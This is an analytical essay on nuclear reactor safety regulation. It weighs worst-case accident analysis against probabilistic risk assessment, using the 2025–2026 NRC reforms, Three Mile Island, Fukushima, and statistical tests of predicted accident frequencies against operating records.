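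In a third example, specialists spent four weeks studying whether packages in a store would overheat if the ventilation failed, and replied that they could not prove that no radioactive material would escape. The safety team therefore assumed a release and found that it needed an extra fan with its own electricity supply and generator. When the specialists looked again, they realized that they had ignored heat loss by conduction. With more realistic assumptions, no release could reasonably occur.

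The guide's most general argument is that overstating an accident can make harmful inspections appear worthwhile. Suppose that an accident expected once in 1,000 years would expose 20 workers to 100 rem each. Their combined dose would be 2,000 person-rem, or an average of 2 person-rem a year. Regular inspections that prevent the accident but expose the inspectors to 1 person-rem a year appear worthwhile. But if the analyst has made the accident look ten times worse than it is, the inspections prevent only 0.2 person-rem a year and cause five times as much exposure as they prevent.

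Conservatism can also distort a PRA. A common formula for workers' risk assumes that every worker is present at every accident. Keeping one post staffed around the clock typically takes about five workers, so the formula overstates each worker's risk about fivefold. If an analyst estimates fire risk conservatively and flood risk realistically, the owner may spend money on fire protection that would have done more good if spent on flood protection.

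These examples make the claim plausible, but they do not show how common the harm is. The guide does not name the facilities, and its sponsors would save money if regulators accepted less conservatism. None of the cases involves an injury. Unneeded equipment is easier to notice than an accident that a generous margin prevented. The guide does not propose abandoning conservatism in worst-case analysis, and it considers insufficient conservatism a potentially major weakness. Its examples support better calculations and earlier conversations between specialists and operators, but provide much less support for relaxing limits throughout an industry.

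### Executive Order 14300

President Trump made the case for doing that on 23 May 2025, in Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. He accused the NRC of trying to "insulate Americans from the most remote risks" without proper regard for the cost. He wrote that 133 of the reactors the United States authorized between 1954 and 1978 were completed, but only two of those authorized since then had entered commercial operation. He ordered the NRC to revise all its regulations within 18 months. The revisions had to include thresholds, based on data where feasible, that would focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks".

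The order doesn't define "credible" or estimate how much worst-case requirements add to the cost of a reactor. That cost can't be estimated from the number of reactors, because electricity demand also grew more slowly after the 1970s and many projects ran far over budget. Trump's better argument is that other sources of energy have risks too, including air pollution. If an unnecessary requirement stops a reactor and a utility burns coal instead, the requirement may cause deaths. But anyone using this argument against a particular rule has to show that the rule stops reactors and that something more dangerous replaces them.

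In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop the principle that companies must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", known as ALARA. Opponents of ALARA make complaints similar to those made about worst-case analysis, although ALARA mainly concerns routine exposure and is not a form of worst-case analysis. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, explains that ALARA has worked alongside fixed dose limits for 50 years. It requires companies to keep doses as far below those limits as is practical.

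Companies complained that "reasonable" was subjective, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq (2026) that describes the NRC's proposed changes as removing "unnecessary conservatisms". The NRC would replace the term with fixed steps. Above 0.1 rem a year, workers would need training, and above 0.5 rem, employers would have to monitor each worker's dose. The usual limit would remain 5 rem. Companies could justify protective measures by comparing their cost with the value of the radiation dose they prevent, set for example at $5,200 per person-rem. At that rate, preventing 10 person-rem would be worth $52,000, so a company would not need to install a $100,000 shield to do it.

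Trump had also told the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level. The NRC kept the model because it found the evidence did not support a safe threshold. This weakens the scientific case for the change. The Safety Case Forum's figure for workers is equivalent to one death per 2,000 person-rem. At that rate, if 1,000 workers each received one extra rem, the expected number of deaths among them would be 0.5, even if they all stayed below the limit.

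Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" and that the standards for exposure would not change. The ordinary annual limits would stay the same, but the proposal would let a worker receive up to twice the annual limit in one year, as long as the five-year total stayed within the limit, and would let companies apply for higher limits on doses to the public. McDermott reports that the NRC expects the remaining standards and industry practice to keep doses low.

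The proposal also shows that a regulator can't always satisfy the complaints about subjectivity and cost together. "Reasonably" is vague, but it lets an inspector ask for a cheap improvement and a company refuse an expensive one. With fixed steps, both sides know what to expect, but a company could choose not to analyze projected public doses below 0.025 rem a year, so it might never look for a cheap way to reduce them.

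The NRC tried to relax its treatment of large pipe breaks long before Trump's order. In 2005 it proposed letting companies analyze the largest breaks with less pessimistic assumptions, because it thought they happened less than once in 100,000 reactor-years. It based the line between these and smaller breaks partly on estimates from a panel of experts, so the proposal would have replaced one judgment with another. The staff withdrew the rule in 2012, after the Fukushima accident, and the agency abandoned it in 2016.

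The NRC's July 2026 proposal on reactor licensing reopens the question by letting companies submit alternatives to the emergency cooling criteria, though a company could presumably still use the existing ones. The NRC presents the proposal partly as its response to the instruction about "credible, realistic risks". *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the agency also wants to match earthquake requirements more closely to risk.

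### A choice of worst cases for microreactors

Microreactors are small reactors, with outputs from a few kilowatts to tens of megawatts, that companies hope to build in factories. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) proposes licensing them within 6 to 12 months. To qualify, a company would have to show that an accident would give a person at the edge of the site a dose of no more than 1 rem, about three times what an average American receives from natural sources in a year.

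The National Law Review (2026) explains that the company could choose between two methods of showing this. For a maximum hypothetical accident, the analyst assumes a release severe enough to cover anything that might happen. For a maximum credible accident, the analyst may leave out assumptions that are physically unrealistic or overly conservative.

Suppose a designer first assumes that the protective coating on all the fuel fails, and calculates a dose of 4 rem, which is too high for the reactor to qualify. The designer then argues that no realistic temperature could damage more than a tenth of the coating. This reduces the dose to 0.4 rem, and the reactor qualifies. If the argument is right, the second answer is better, because an impossible accident shouldn't exclude a reactor. If it is wrong, the NRC will have admitted a reactor that should have failed, and under the proposal it would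 not define an emergency planning zone around the plant.

Because the company chooses the method, the stricter one can't exclude a reactor that passes the other. Airliner designers, by contrast, must satisfy both the worst-case and the probabilistic requirements. The microreactor proposal also limits the uranium, thorium and plutonium in the reactor to 10 tonnes, a safeguard that an error in the dose calculation would not affect. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* rightly objects that mass is only a proxy for the danger. Two reactors with the same amount of fuel can contain very different amounts of radioactive material if one has been running at much higher power. But an inspector can check the mass of fuel more easily than an argument about fuel coatings.

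Worst-case analysis may be the cheaper option here. According to POWER Magazine, the simplicity of these reactors makes the maximum hypothetical accident practical and the review faster. If the dose from even an exaggerated release stays below 1 rem, the designer doesn't have to estimate how often each accident would happen. Pessimistic assumptions therefore cost little when a reactor passes easily, but they are expensive when it could pass only with a more realistic calculation.

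The NRC estimates that the microreactor rule would save the agency and the industry $3.76 billion at a 7 percent annual discount rate, or $11.84 billion at 3 percent. These are the largest cost figures in the current debate, but they do not measure the cost of conservatism, because the NRC expects the savings to come mainly from fewer exemption requests and simpler reviews. The savings also depend on how many companies apply.

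Trump's deadline for finishing the whole revision was 23 November 2026. By then the NRC had completed new procedures for licensing hearings and a rule that lets companies reuse safety data from military and Energy Department reactors (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*, October). The microreactor, radiation and reactor-licensing rules were apparently still proposals.

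Opponents of the revision say it lacks a technical basis. Their case is strong on ALARA, because the NRC kept the model of harm that rule rests on. It is weaker where engineers can show that an assumption is physically impossible. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, warned when Trump signed the order that it would weaken independent oversight. His organization was also skeptical of the rule on reusing data.

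Oversight matters more when companies are allowed to argue about which accidents are credible, because somebody has to check their arguments. Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "most experienced folks". On 17 November the NRC published a rule to narrow the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). Unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December, the committee will lose its regular reviews of safety research and its right to recommend new rules and receive an answer within 90 days. The committee's chairman has supported the change. But the committee complained in 1999 about arbitrary appeals to defense in depth, so the NRC may also be losing a useful critic of unnecessary conservatism.

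## Which accidents does each method leave out?

A regulator can choose a sensible worst case, calculate it fairly, and still leave a plant unprepared for the accident that happens. Advocates of PRA say that a short list of severe accidents will leave out ordinary mishaps that get worse. Defenders of worst-case analysis answer that a PRA leaves accidents out too, which makes the plant look safer than it is because a missing sequence adds nothing to the calculated core damage frequency. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 give each side evidence against the other.

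### Three Mile Island

Before dawn on 28 March 1979, the water supply to the steam system failed at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose in the cooling system and a relief valve opened, as its designers intended, but it stuck open when the pressure fell. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The plant had emergency pumps for a leak of this size. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that they started automatically and would have saved the core if the operators had left them alone.

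The operators thought the valve was closed, because a light in the control room showed that it had received the signal to close. They also saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the system's pressure. The stuck valve was at the top of this tank, so the level there rose even though the core was losing water. The operators had been trained not to let the tank fill completely, so they cut the emergency water flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the fuel was then left uncovered and overheated.

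The worst-case rules already covered small leaks, but an analyst following the single-failure criterion would assume the loss of only one set of pumps. The crew turned down all the sets because of one mistaken belief, a common-cause failure. Leaving operators out of the analysis is conservative only if they can never make an accident worse. Roger Mattson, an NRC official, told the President's Commission that his colleagues had considered it conservative because they saw the operator as "a force for good."

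Focusing on large pipe breaks made this assumption easier to hold, because a large break empties a reactor so quickly that only automatic equipment can respond in time. A small leak develops slowly, and its outcome depends on what the operators do. The President's Commission suspected that the designers of the control room at Three Mile Island had concentrated on large breaks and neglected what operators would need in a slow accident. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and operators had no way to pick out the important ones. No instrument showed directly that the cooling water was turning to steam.

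The utility and the NRC had also agreed during licensing that hydrogen would not reach a significant level in the containment until weeks after a large break. The small leak produced enough hydrogen to burn within ten hours. Between 44 and 63 percent of the zirconium oxidized, compared with the 1 percent that the emergency cooling rules allow. The containment withstood the burn, so one barrier designed for the large break protected the public from an accident its designers had not foreseen.

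### What the *Reactor Safety Study* had identified

Four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, Rasmussen's team had ranked small leaks and human error among the leading risks, but it had not described the exact sequence of events or identified how people would cause it. Early PRAs dealt mainly with errors of omission, such as forgetting to reopen a valve, whereas the crew at Three Mile Island deliberately turned down equipment that was working.

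Identifying a class of accident is also different from predicting when one will happen. The President's Commission argued that, by the study's own figures, an accident like this "should have been expected" in the more than 400 reactor-years that American plants had run. That may be fair for the leak, but it is harder to defend for the ruined core, because the study's overall estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years implied only about a 2 percent chance of a melt in that time.

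The NRC had not systematically used the study when it reviewed designs. According to the NRC's short history, the agency had disavowed the executive summary two months before the accident, and a senior official recalled that this "had a chilling effect on the staff". After the accident, the commission's investigators and others called for more risk assessment, and PRA recovered.

A more specific warning had come in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power, and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so there was no serious harm. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote that the same event at full power would quite possibly have damaged the fuel. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee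 Valley Authority also recognized the danger more than a year before Three Mile Island, but nobody warned the utilities.

### The tsunami at Fukushima

Engineers designed the Fukushima Daiichi plant against a specific tsunami, as worst-case analysis requires. When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) obtained its construction permits, it used the wave that had reached Japan from Chile in 1960. The company later revised the height several times. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), a report from the US National Academies, gives these figures, measured from a local sea-level mark:

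| Date | Basis | Height at Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–1972 | The 1960 tsunami from Chile | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | A new method from Japan's civil engineering society | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | TEPCO trial calculation, large earthquake anywhere along the Japan Trench | 8.4–10.2 m |
| 2008 | TEPCO trial calculation, model of a tsunami in the year 869 | 8.7–9.2 m |
| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer tide and seabed data | 6.1 m |
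| 11 March 2011 | The wave that arrived | About 13 m |

The first four reactors stood on ground 10 meters high, and most of the emergency diesel generators were lower, at about 2 meters. The water reached a height of 15.5 meters and flooded the area around the reactors up to 5.5 meters deep. It damaged generators, batteries, pumps and electrical panels, and three reactors melted down within 72 hours.

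*Insights Concerning the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident Vol. 2*, by the Atomic Energy Society of Japan, calls the 2011 tsunami something "no one had anticipated". *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, by Synolakis and Kânoğlu, takes the opposite view, and TEPCO's own work supports it. In one of the company's 2008 trial calculations, the water ran up to 15.7 meters at the southern end of the site, 20 centimeters higher than it did in 2011. By 2001, researchers had also found evidence that very large tsunamis struck this coast every 800 to 1,100 years. Under Japan's 2006 guidelines, plant owners were to design for ground shaking expected about once in 10,000 years. By the same standard, a tsunami that came about once in 1,000 years belonged in the design basis.

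TEPCO had reasons for waiting. It had no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, and neither the government nor the civil engineers thought a large tsunami could start there. Its own surveys found deposits from the tsunami of 869 no higher than 4 meters, and none south of the plant. The company asked the civil engineers for another review, which they expected to finish in about 2012. The National Research Council still found the lack of urgency puzzling, because TEPCO was acting promptly on new information about earthquakes at the same plant. TEPCO could have sealed doors or moved some equipment uphill without rebuilding the harbor. These steps might not have saved the reactors, but they could have given the operators more time.

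An NRC task force similarly concluded that the design tsunami was chosen too optimistically and without fully considering the historical record, according to Legal Planet's *Going Beyond the “Design-Basis Event”*. The article compares this with New Orleans, where planners of the flood defenses excluded some past hurricanes as outliers.

Onagawa, another Japanese plant, shows that a designer using the same method could have chosen better. It was 80 kilometers from the epicenter, compared with 150 for Fukushima Daiichi, and also faced a wave of about 13 meters, but its main buildings stood at 14.8 meters. Water got into one basement and disabled two diesel generators, but one grid line and the remaining generators still worked, and all three reactors shut down safely.

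### Why the PRAs did not correct the error

TEPCO's PRAs put the core damage frequency at its plants at about one in a million per reactor-year. According to an appendix by the National Research Council, Japanese PRAs considered only events that began inside the plant, which excluded tsunamis. Japan's nuclear society had published guidelines for earthquake PRAs in 2006 but had none for tsunamis when the 2011 tsunami struck. The regulator had decided in 2003 to let the companies choose whether to carry out PRAs.

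The analysts did consider a station blackout, but they studied one reactor at a time and assumed that a neighboring reactor could supply power. Unit 5 got power from a generator that survived at Unit 6, but Units 1, 2 and 3 had no such help because the same flood had reached their neighbors. In 2014 most US PRAs also treated each reactor separately, and only a few covered external floods.

An advocate of PRA can fairly say that these were narrow studies and that a full one would have done better. Suppose that an analyst in 2008 had given only a 10 percent chance to the theory that a tsunami would flood the plant about once in 1,000 years. The expected frequency would have been

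$$0.1 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

a year, or 100 times the core damage frequency that TEPCO had calculated from all other causes. The company would not have had to decide whether the theory was right before taking it seriously.

But the analyst would first have had to include the theory. The official hazard map of 2005 gave a maximum magnitude of about 8 for earthquakes off this coast. The 2011 earthquake was magnitude 9, which releases roughly 30 times as much energy. The mapmakers had divided the sea floor into zones and not considered an earthquake that broke through several at once. Older magnitude scales also level off at around 8, so the historical records may have understated the largest earthquakes. A PRA based on the official map would have repeated the mistake in the design basis and produced a reassuringly low estimate of the risk.

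The events after the power failed were much less surprising. In 1981 Oak Ridge researchers studied a hypothetical long blackout at Browns Ferry, an Alabama plant with reactors similar to Fukushima's. They found that battery life would largely determine how the accident unfolded, that operators would be "flying blind" once the batteries failed, and that training had not prepared them for it. The National Research Council agreed that Fukushima was not a technical surprise. Engineers had already analyzed this kind of meltdown, but TEPCO's analysts had left out the flood that could cause it.

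### Three critics of both methods

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents come from the structure of a system and that better analysis will not remove them. He thought systems were dangerous when they were both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that neither the designers nor the operators expect. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly triggers the next, leaving little time to recover. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely disrupts the others. Perrow thought nuclear reactors were both complex and tightly coupled, and that extra safety equipment would make them more complex. He concluded that the risks of nuclear power outweighed any reasonable benefit.

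The President's Commission had also called an accident like Three Mile Island "eventually inevitable", in a passage quoted by Physics Today. It meant inevitable given the poor training, the badly designed control room and the ignored warnings, all of which people could correct. Davis-Besse supports the commission's reading, because several engineers had understood the interaction a year before Three Mile Island. Perrow could answer that large organizations receive many warnings and learn which one mattered only after the accident.

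Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that a system can be unsafe even when every component does what its designers specified. She often uses the example of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Investigators thought the jolt of the legs unfolding had probably produced a brief signal that the software treated as touchdown, causing it to shut off the engines while the lander was still about 40 meters up. The legs and the software could both have met their specifications. An analyst who searches a fault tree for broken parts could miss this accident, and so could a designer who adds a spare for each part.

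Fukushima is a similar case, although it started with a real loss of power. Unit 1 had a condenser that could cool the reactor without pumps as long as certain valves stayed open. When the valves' control circuits lost battery power, they automatically signaled the valves to close, which would have been the safe response to a broken pipe. The motors still had enough power to close them, and the reactor lost its cooling. In Unit 2 the power supplies failed in a slightly different order, and the cooling system's valves stayed open, so the system ran for many hours. The National Research Council notes that a risk analyst would need far more detail than usual about software and circuits to find such a problem.

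Leveson proposes instead examining each control action and asking when it would be dangerous. For example, closing the valves is safe if a pipe has broken but dangerous if no other cooling is available. An engineer can find that conflict without knowing how often floods occur. The method still relies on someone asking about the right action. It also produces no frequencies, so it gives less help in deciding which of many conflicts to fix first.

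John Downer, a sociologist of technology, argues that some accidents happen because a belief that was reasonable at the time turned out to be false. He calls these epistemic accidents. They happen because engineers have to judge a new machine from theories and tests, and no test reproduces every condition of real use. His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its cabin roof in flight in 1988. One flight attendant died. Boeing's engineers had expected a crack in the skin to open a small flap and release the air gradually. Tests on a new fuselage had not reproduced the condition of the old aircraft, in which glued joints had separated in salty air and many tiny cracks had joined up.

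The Aloha accident is weaker evidence for Downer's argument than he needs. Boeing had warned airlines about the glued joints years earlier, and accident investigators blamed Aloha's maintenance program for missing the damage. No laboratory test had fully revealed the danger, but experience in service had begun to reveal it. Downer accepts that engineers learn from such accidents, and he attributes the safety of modern airliners largely to long service and cautious design changes. Learning from accidents does little to make a technology safe if few examples are in use or if its first serious failure would be intolerable.

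### Near misses, new models and portable pumps

Regulators have tried to learn from accidents that almost happened. Under the NRC's precursor program, analysts take a real event, such as a valve that stuck open, enter it into the plant's risk model as a fact, and calculate the chance that it would have led to core damage. They can then spot a dangerous event even if nobody was hurt. But this works only if the model includes the right human mistakes and someone acts on the result. At Davis-Besse, engineers recognized the danger without such a program, but their warning did not reach the people running similar reactors.

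The National Research Council recommended that US analysts extend their PRAs to regional disasters and to several reactors failing together, and account better for operators working under stress. It also cited Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who led the Japanese parliament's investigation of Fukushima. He said the problem was more about identifying events that are not rare but go unrecognized than about estimating rare ones. A tsunami that comes about once every thousand years fits his description, at least compared with the one-in-a-million figure in TEPCO's PRA.

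Engineers can also protect a plant against a type of damage without knowing what will cause it. INPO (2012), an American nuclear industry institute, concluded from Fukushima that plants had to prepare for the unexpected as well as the accidents in their design basis. In 2012 the NRC ordered plants to be able to cope indefinitely without their permanent electricity supplies. The industry's response, called FLEX, relies partly on portable pumps and generators that workers can connect after an accident. According to NRC's *Section 7. Fukushima Issues*, a separate order covered instruments for used-fuel pools, and the agency added requirements for beyond-design-basis accidents to its regulations in 2019.

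The same pump can help after a tsunami, an attack or a solar storm that brings down the grid, and nobody has to estimate how often each will happen. The pump is also simple and separate from the rest of the plant, which partly addresses Perrow's objection that safety equipment adds complexity.

TEPCO had unintentionally tested this approach. After a 2007 earthquake at another of its plants, it gave Fukushima Daiichi an earthquake-resistant emergency center and a fire-fighting system that could also inject water into the reactors. Both were intended for earthquakes, but they also helped the crew after the 2011 tsunami. At the neighboring Fukushima Daini plant, workers replaced flooded motors and laid nearly nine kilometers of temporary cable, and none of the four reactors melted down. Those workers had one outside power line and working instruments, which the Daiichi crew lacked.

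FLEX also depends on assumptions. The plan for the Peach Bottom plant assumed that the installed batteries would survive. The National Research Council warned that without any power, operators would have a few hours at most to prevent core damage. If they took longer, radiation might keep them from reaching the connection points for the portable equipment.

### Separate gaps and shared ones

The council called the design-basis approach "clearly inadequate" for preventing core melts. NEI Magazine quotes its statement that Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima all began with beyond-design-basis events. That is misleading for Three Mile Island, where a small leak became a disaster because the crew cut the cooling. Worst-case analysis tends to leave out such accidents because its rules limit how many things may go wrong after the first failure. A PRA has no such limit, and Rasmussen's team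 had already found this class of accident by tracing combinations of ordinary failures.

PRA has a different weakness. Analysts tend to leave out whatever they cannot put a number on, and Rasmussen's team excluded sabotage for this reason. A regulator can require guards or a containment without estimating how often they would be needed. The same weakness affects estimates of harm. The likely cost of Fukushima was about 33 times what the NRC had assumed for an accident at Peach Bottom when it calculated whether filtered vents were worth their price. The accidents and sites differ, so the vents were not necessarily worth 33 times more, but the comparison shows how much the answer depends on which losses and conditions the analyst includes.

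Neither method protects against a false belief that both sets of analysts share, such as the belief that the largest earthquakes could not happen off Fukushima, or against a control circuit whose behavior in a blackout nobody has traced. Using both methods would have helped at Three Mile Island, where Rasmussen's results contradicted the regulators' priorities. At Fukushima, using both would probably have produced two wrong answers, unless someone had given weight to the minority view among geologists. A rule requiring cooling to continue with the basements flooded would have addressed the danger more directly, and engineers could have met it without settling how large the earthquake might be.

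## Do calculated accident frequencies match experience?

A single disaster like Fukushima doesn't prove that TEPCO's estimate of one in a million was wrong, because even a one-in-a-million accident can happen in the first year. A fair test compares the calculated frequency with the record of many machines over a long time, and no existing record is long enough to test the rarest accidents.

### What a clean record can show

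Suppose that an accident happens at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per reactor-year. The chance of seeing none in $n$ reactor-years is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that would still leave a 5 percent chance of a clean record is given by

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ reactor-years without an accident, one can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$. The limit given earlier for the Navy's certified submarines comes from the same rule.

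Confirming a rate of one accident per million reactor-years would require three million reactor-years without an accident. GRS, a German nuclear safety research organization, counts 415 operating reactors, so this would take about 7,200 years. If one accident happened during that time, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 million reactor-years. Even confirming a rate of one per 10,000 reactor-years, the figure that the NRC's staff use for core damage, would require 30,000 reactor-years without an accident.

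National records are much shorter. In 2011 India's prime minister called the safety record of the country's reactors "impeccable" after 335 reactor-years. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, points out that such a record is weak evidence of safety. By the time he wrote, India had reached 394 reactor-years without a major accident, which by the $3/n$ rule shows only that such accidents happen less than about once in 130 reactor-years. If the true rate were one in 1,000, India would have had a 67 percent chance of a clean record.

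The *Reactor Safety Study* made a similar mistake. It treated it as significant that reactors of the kind it studied had run for some 200 reactor-years without a core melt. That record supports an upper limit of about one core melt in 67 reactor-years, which is 300 times higher than the study's estimate of one in 20,000.

Experience can refute a bad estimate much faster than it can confirm a good one. Raju's example is the Boeing 787, which used a new kind of lithium-ion battery. Boeing estimated that a battery would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000. If Boeing had been right, the chance of two such events so soon would have been about one in 74,000.

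### The first estimates for reactors

In the mid-1960s, the AEC obtained two estimates of how often a reactor would have a major accident. They ranged from once in 500 years of operation to once in ten quadrillion, a factor of 20 trillion. Wellock adds that the regulatory staff considered them useless. By the most pessimistic figure in the second estimate, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one major accident. A few years of operation could not show which estimate was closer, because 100 reactor-years without a major accident were likely under either.

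Estimates for failed shutdowns differed almost as widely. E. P. Epler and the AEC's staff thought that a reactor's automatic shutdown system would fail about once in 1,000 attempts. General Electric put the chance of an accident involving a failed shutdown at $2.4 \times 10^{-15}$, or about one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer of the AEC called this "nonsense" and complained to his superiors about "fake probabilities". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

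An analyst can get a number as small as General Electric's by assuming that five safeguards fail independently, each once in 1,000 times, so that all five fail together once in $10^{15}$ times. Epler's estimate allowed for common-cause failures.

The dispute led the AEC's staff to set informal targets of one in a million per reactor-year for a major accident and one in 10 million for any single type, such as a failed shutdown. Wellock notes that verifying the second figure would require generations of operating experience. By the $3/n$ rule, it would require 30 million reactor-years without such an accident.

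The parts of the calculation are easier to check. If 100 reactors each shut down five times a year, there are 3,000 shutdowns in six years, enough to test a claim that the system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. In June 1980, operators tried to shut down a General Electric reactor at Browns Ferry in Alabama, and 76 of its 185 control rods did not go fully in because water had collected in piping that the rods shared. The reactor was at reduced power and suffered no damage, and the operators got the remaining rods in after repeated attempts. One partial failure can't establish a failure rate, but it would have been extremely unlikely if General Electric's figure had been even roughly right.

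Officials were still quoting very low accident frequencies as the *Reactor Safety Study* neared completion. Devanney quotes Herbert Kouts, who headed reactor safety research at the AEC, telling the Associated Press in January 1974 that a given reactor would have a major catastrophe once in one to ten billion years. The finished study gave a frequency that low only for the worst accident it calculated.

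### The Lewis review

In 1977 Congressman Morris Udall complained that the NRC had presented the conclusions of the *Reactor Safety Study* as more certain than they were. The NRC asked seven experts to review the study, including Kouts, some earlier critics and some people who had not taken part in the argument before. Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, chaired the group.

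Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the study's estimate for a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that its error ranges were too narrow, but could not say by how much. Lewis answered "That's exactly right" when the interviewer in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the American television program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, asked whether this meant that the findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were.

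Lewis and colleagues could not say whether the study had overestimated or underestimated the risk, because they had found errors in both directions and nobody knew how to weigh them against each other. In March 1975 a workman at Browns Ferry, checking a seal with a candle, set fire to the foam and then to the plant's control cables. The group was not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as the study claimed. They also thought it had probably underestimated common-cause failures. But the crew at Browns Ferry had improvised and kept the core cool, and the study gave operators no credit for being able to improvise. Its analysts had also fallen back on regulators' habit of choosing pessimistic values when unsure.

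Lewis and colleagues accepted expert judgment in principle. They pointed out that racetrack odds are subjective probabilities that agree remarkably well with the results over many races. But oddsmakers see the outcomes of thousands of races. Reactor experts had no comparable record in 1978, because nobody had yet seen a core melt at a commercial water-cooled reactor.

Most of the group considered event trees and fault trees sound and wanted the NRC to use them more, wherever it had enough data or expertise to support the numbers. In a footnote, Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. The largest commercial reactors had then run for about 300 reactor-years, so the limit was only about one in 100. His doubt is the most serious in the report, because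 a PRA of rare accidents is meant to go beyond what experience has already shown.

A later reanalysis suggests that the study's error ranges were too narrow. Erdmann, Leverenz and Lellouche (1981), in *WASH-1400*, reconsidered the estimates of early deaths and included sources of uncertainty that the study had omitted. They raised the uncertainty in the study's probabilities from a factor of 5 either way to a factor of 20. The ratio of the highest to the lowest plausible value therefore grew from 25 to 400. They also thought that the central estimates might be too high, so a study can understate its uncertainty and overstate the danger at the same time.

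In January 1979 the NRC accepted the review. Hendrie (1979), the commission's chairman, sent Congress a policy statement in which the commission withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. In 1975 the NRC had announced that a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of being killed by a reactor accident. Its staff could no longer compare reactors with other dangers without mentioning the wide uncertainty, or use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any decision. They also had to include the Lewis report with every copy of the study they sent out.

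The commission kept PRA and supported its "extended use" in regulation, telling the staff that they could use it to compare accident sequences or designs as long as the data were good enough. Favoring comparisons was sensible, because an error shared by two estimates often cancels out when they are compared but remains in each total. The NRC did not keep to this approach for long. Its 1986 safety goals and its 1998 guide on plant changes both set limits on total risk, so plant owners today must again rely on absolute numbers.

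After the statement, the NRC still had to explain to the public why reactors were safe enough to license. Four days later, Gilinsky (1979), in *Commission Statement on the Reactor Safety Study*, told his fellow commissioners that the explanation should rely heavily on the safety record. American plants had by then run for a little over 400 reactor-years, enough to show that core melts happened less often than about once in 130 reactor-years. The Three Mile Island accident happened nine weeks after his memorandum.

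Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group and later the NRC's head of research, came to view the study more favorably. According to Bartel, Budnitz said in 2015 that it had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". He knew the study and its critics well, but his judgment about the frequencies must rest largely on later PRAs, which use the same method, because experience can test the frequencies only roughly.

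### Predicted and observed reactor accidents

According to IAEA figures that Raju cites, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years by the end of 2012. If about 415 reactors have operated each year since then, the total is now somewhat above 20,000. Three major core-melt accidents have occurred in that time, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl (Soviet Ukraine, 1986) and Fukushima Daiichi, counting Fukushima's three reactors as one accident.

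If the true average rate would lead one to expect $m$ accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more is

$$1 - e^{-m}\left(1 + m + \frac{m^2}{2}\right)$$

| True rate, per reactor-year | Expected accidents ($m$) | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 4 | 76% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.02 | 1 in 760,000 |

Three accidents are unsurprising at a rate of one in 10,000 and very hard to explain at an average rate of one in 100,000.

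The *Reactor Safety Study* does fairly well on this kind of test if one counts only the reactors it covered. American power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years and have had one major core melt. The chance of at least one would be 22 percent at Rasmussen's rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, and 0.5 percent at the older figure of one in a million. But this record would also be unsurprising if the true rate were one in 2,000, ten times Rasmussen's estimate.

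Raju, an Indian physicist, uses the worldwide accident record to test the core damage frequencies that reactor makers give for new designs. Areva of France calculated about one in 1.4 million for its EPR, and Westinghouse gave one in 2 million for its AP1000. Officials of India's nuclear power company gave one in 10 million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam.

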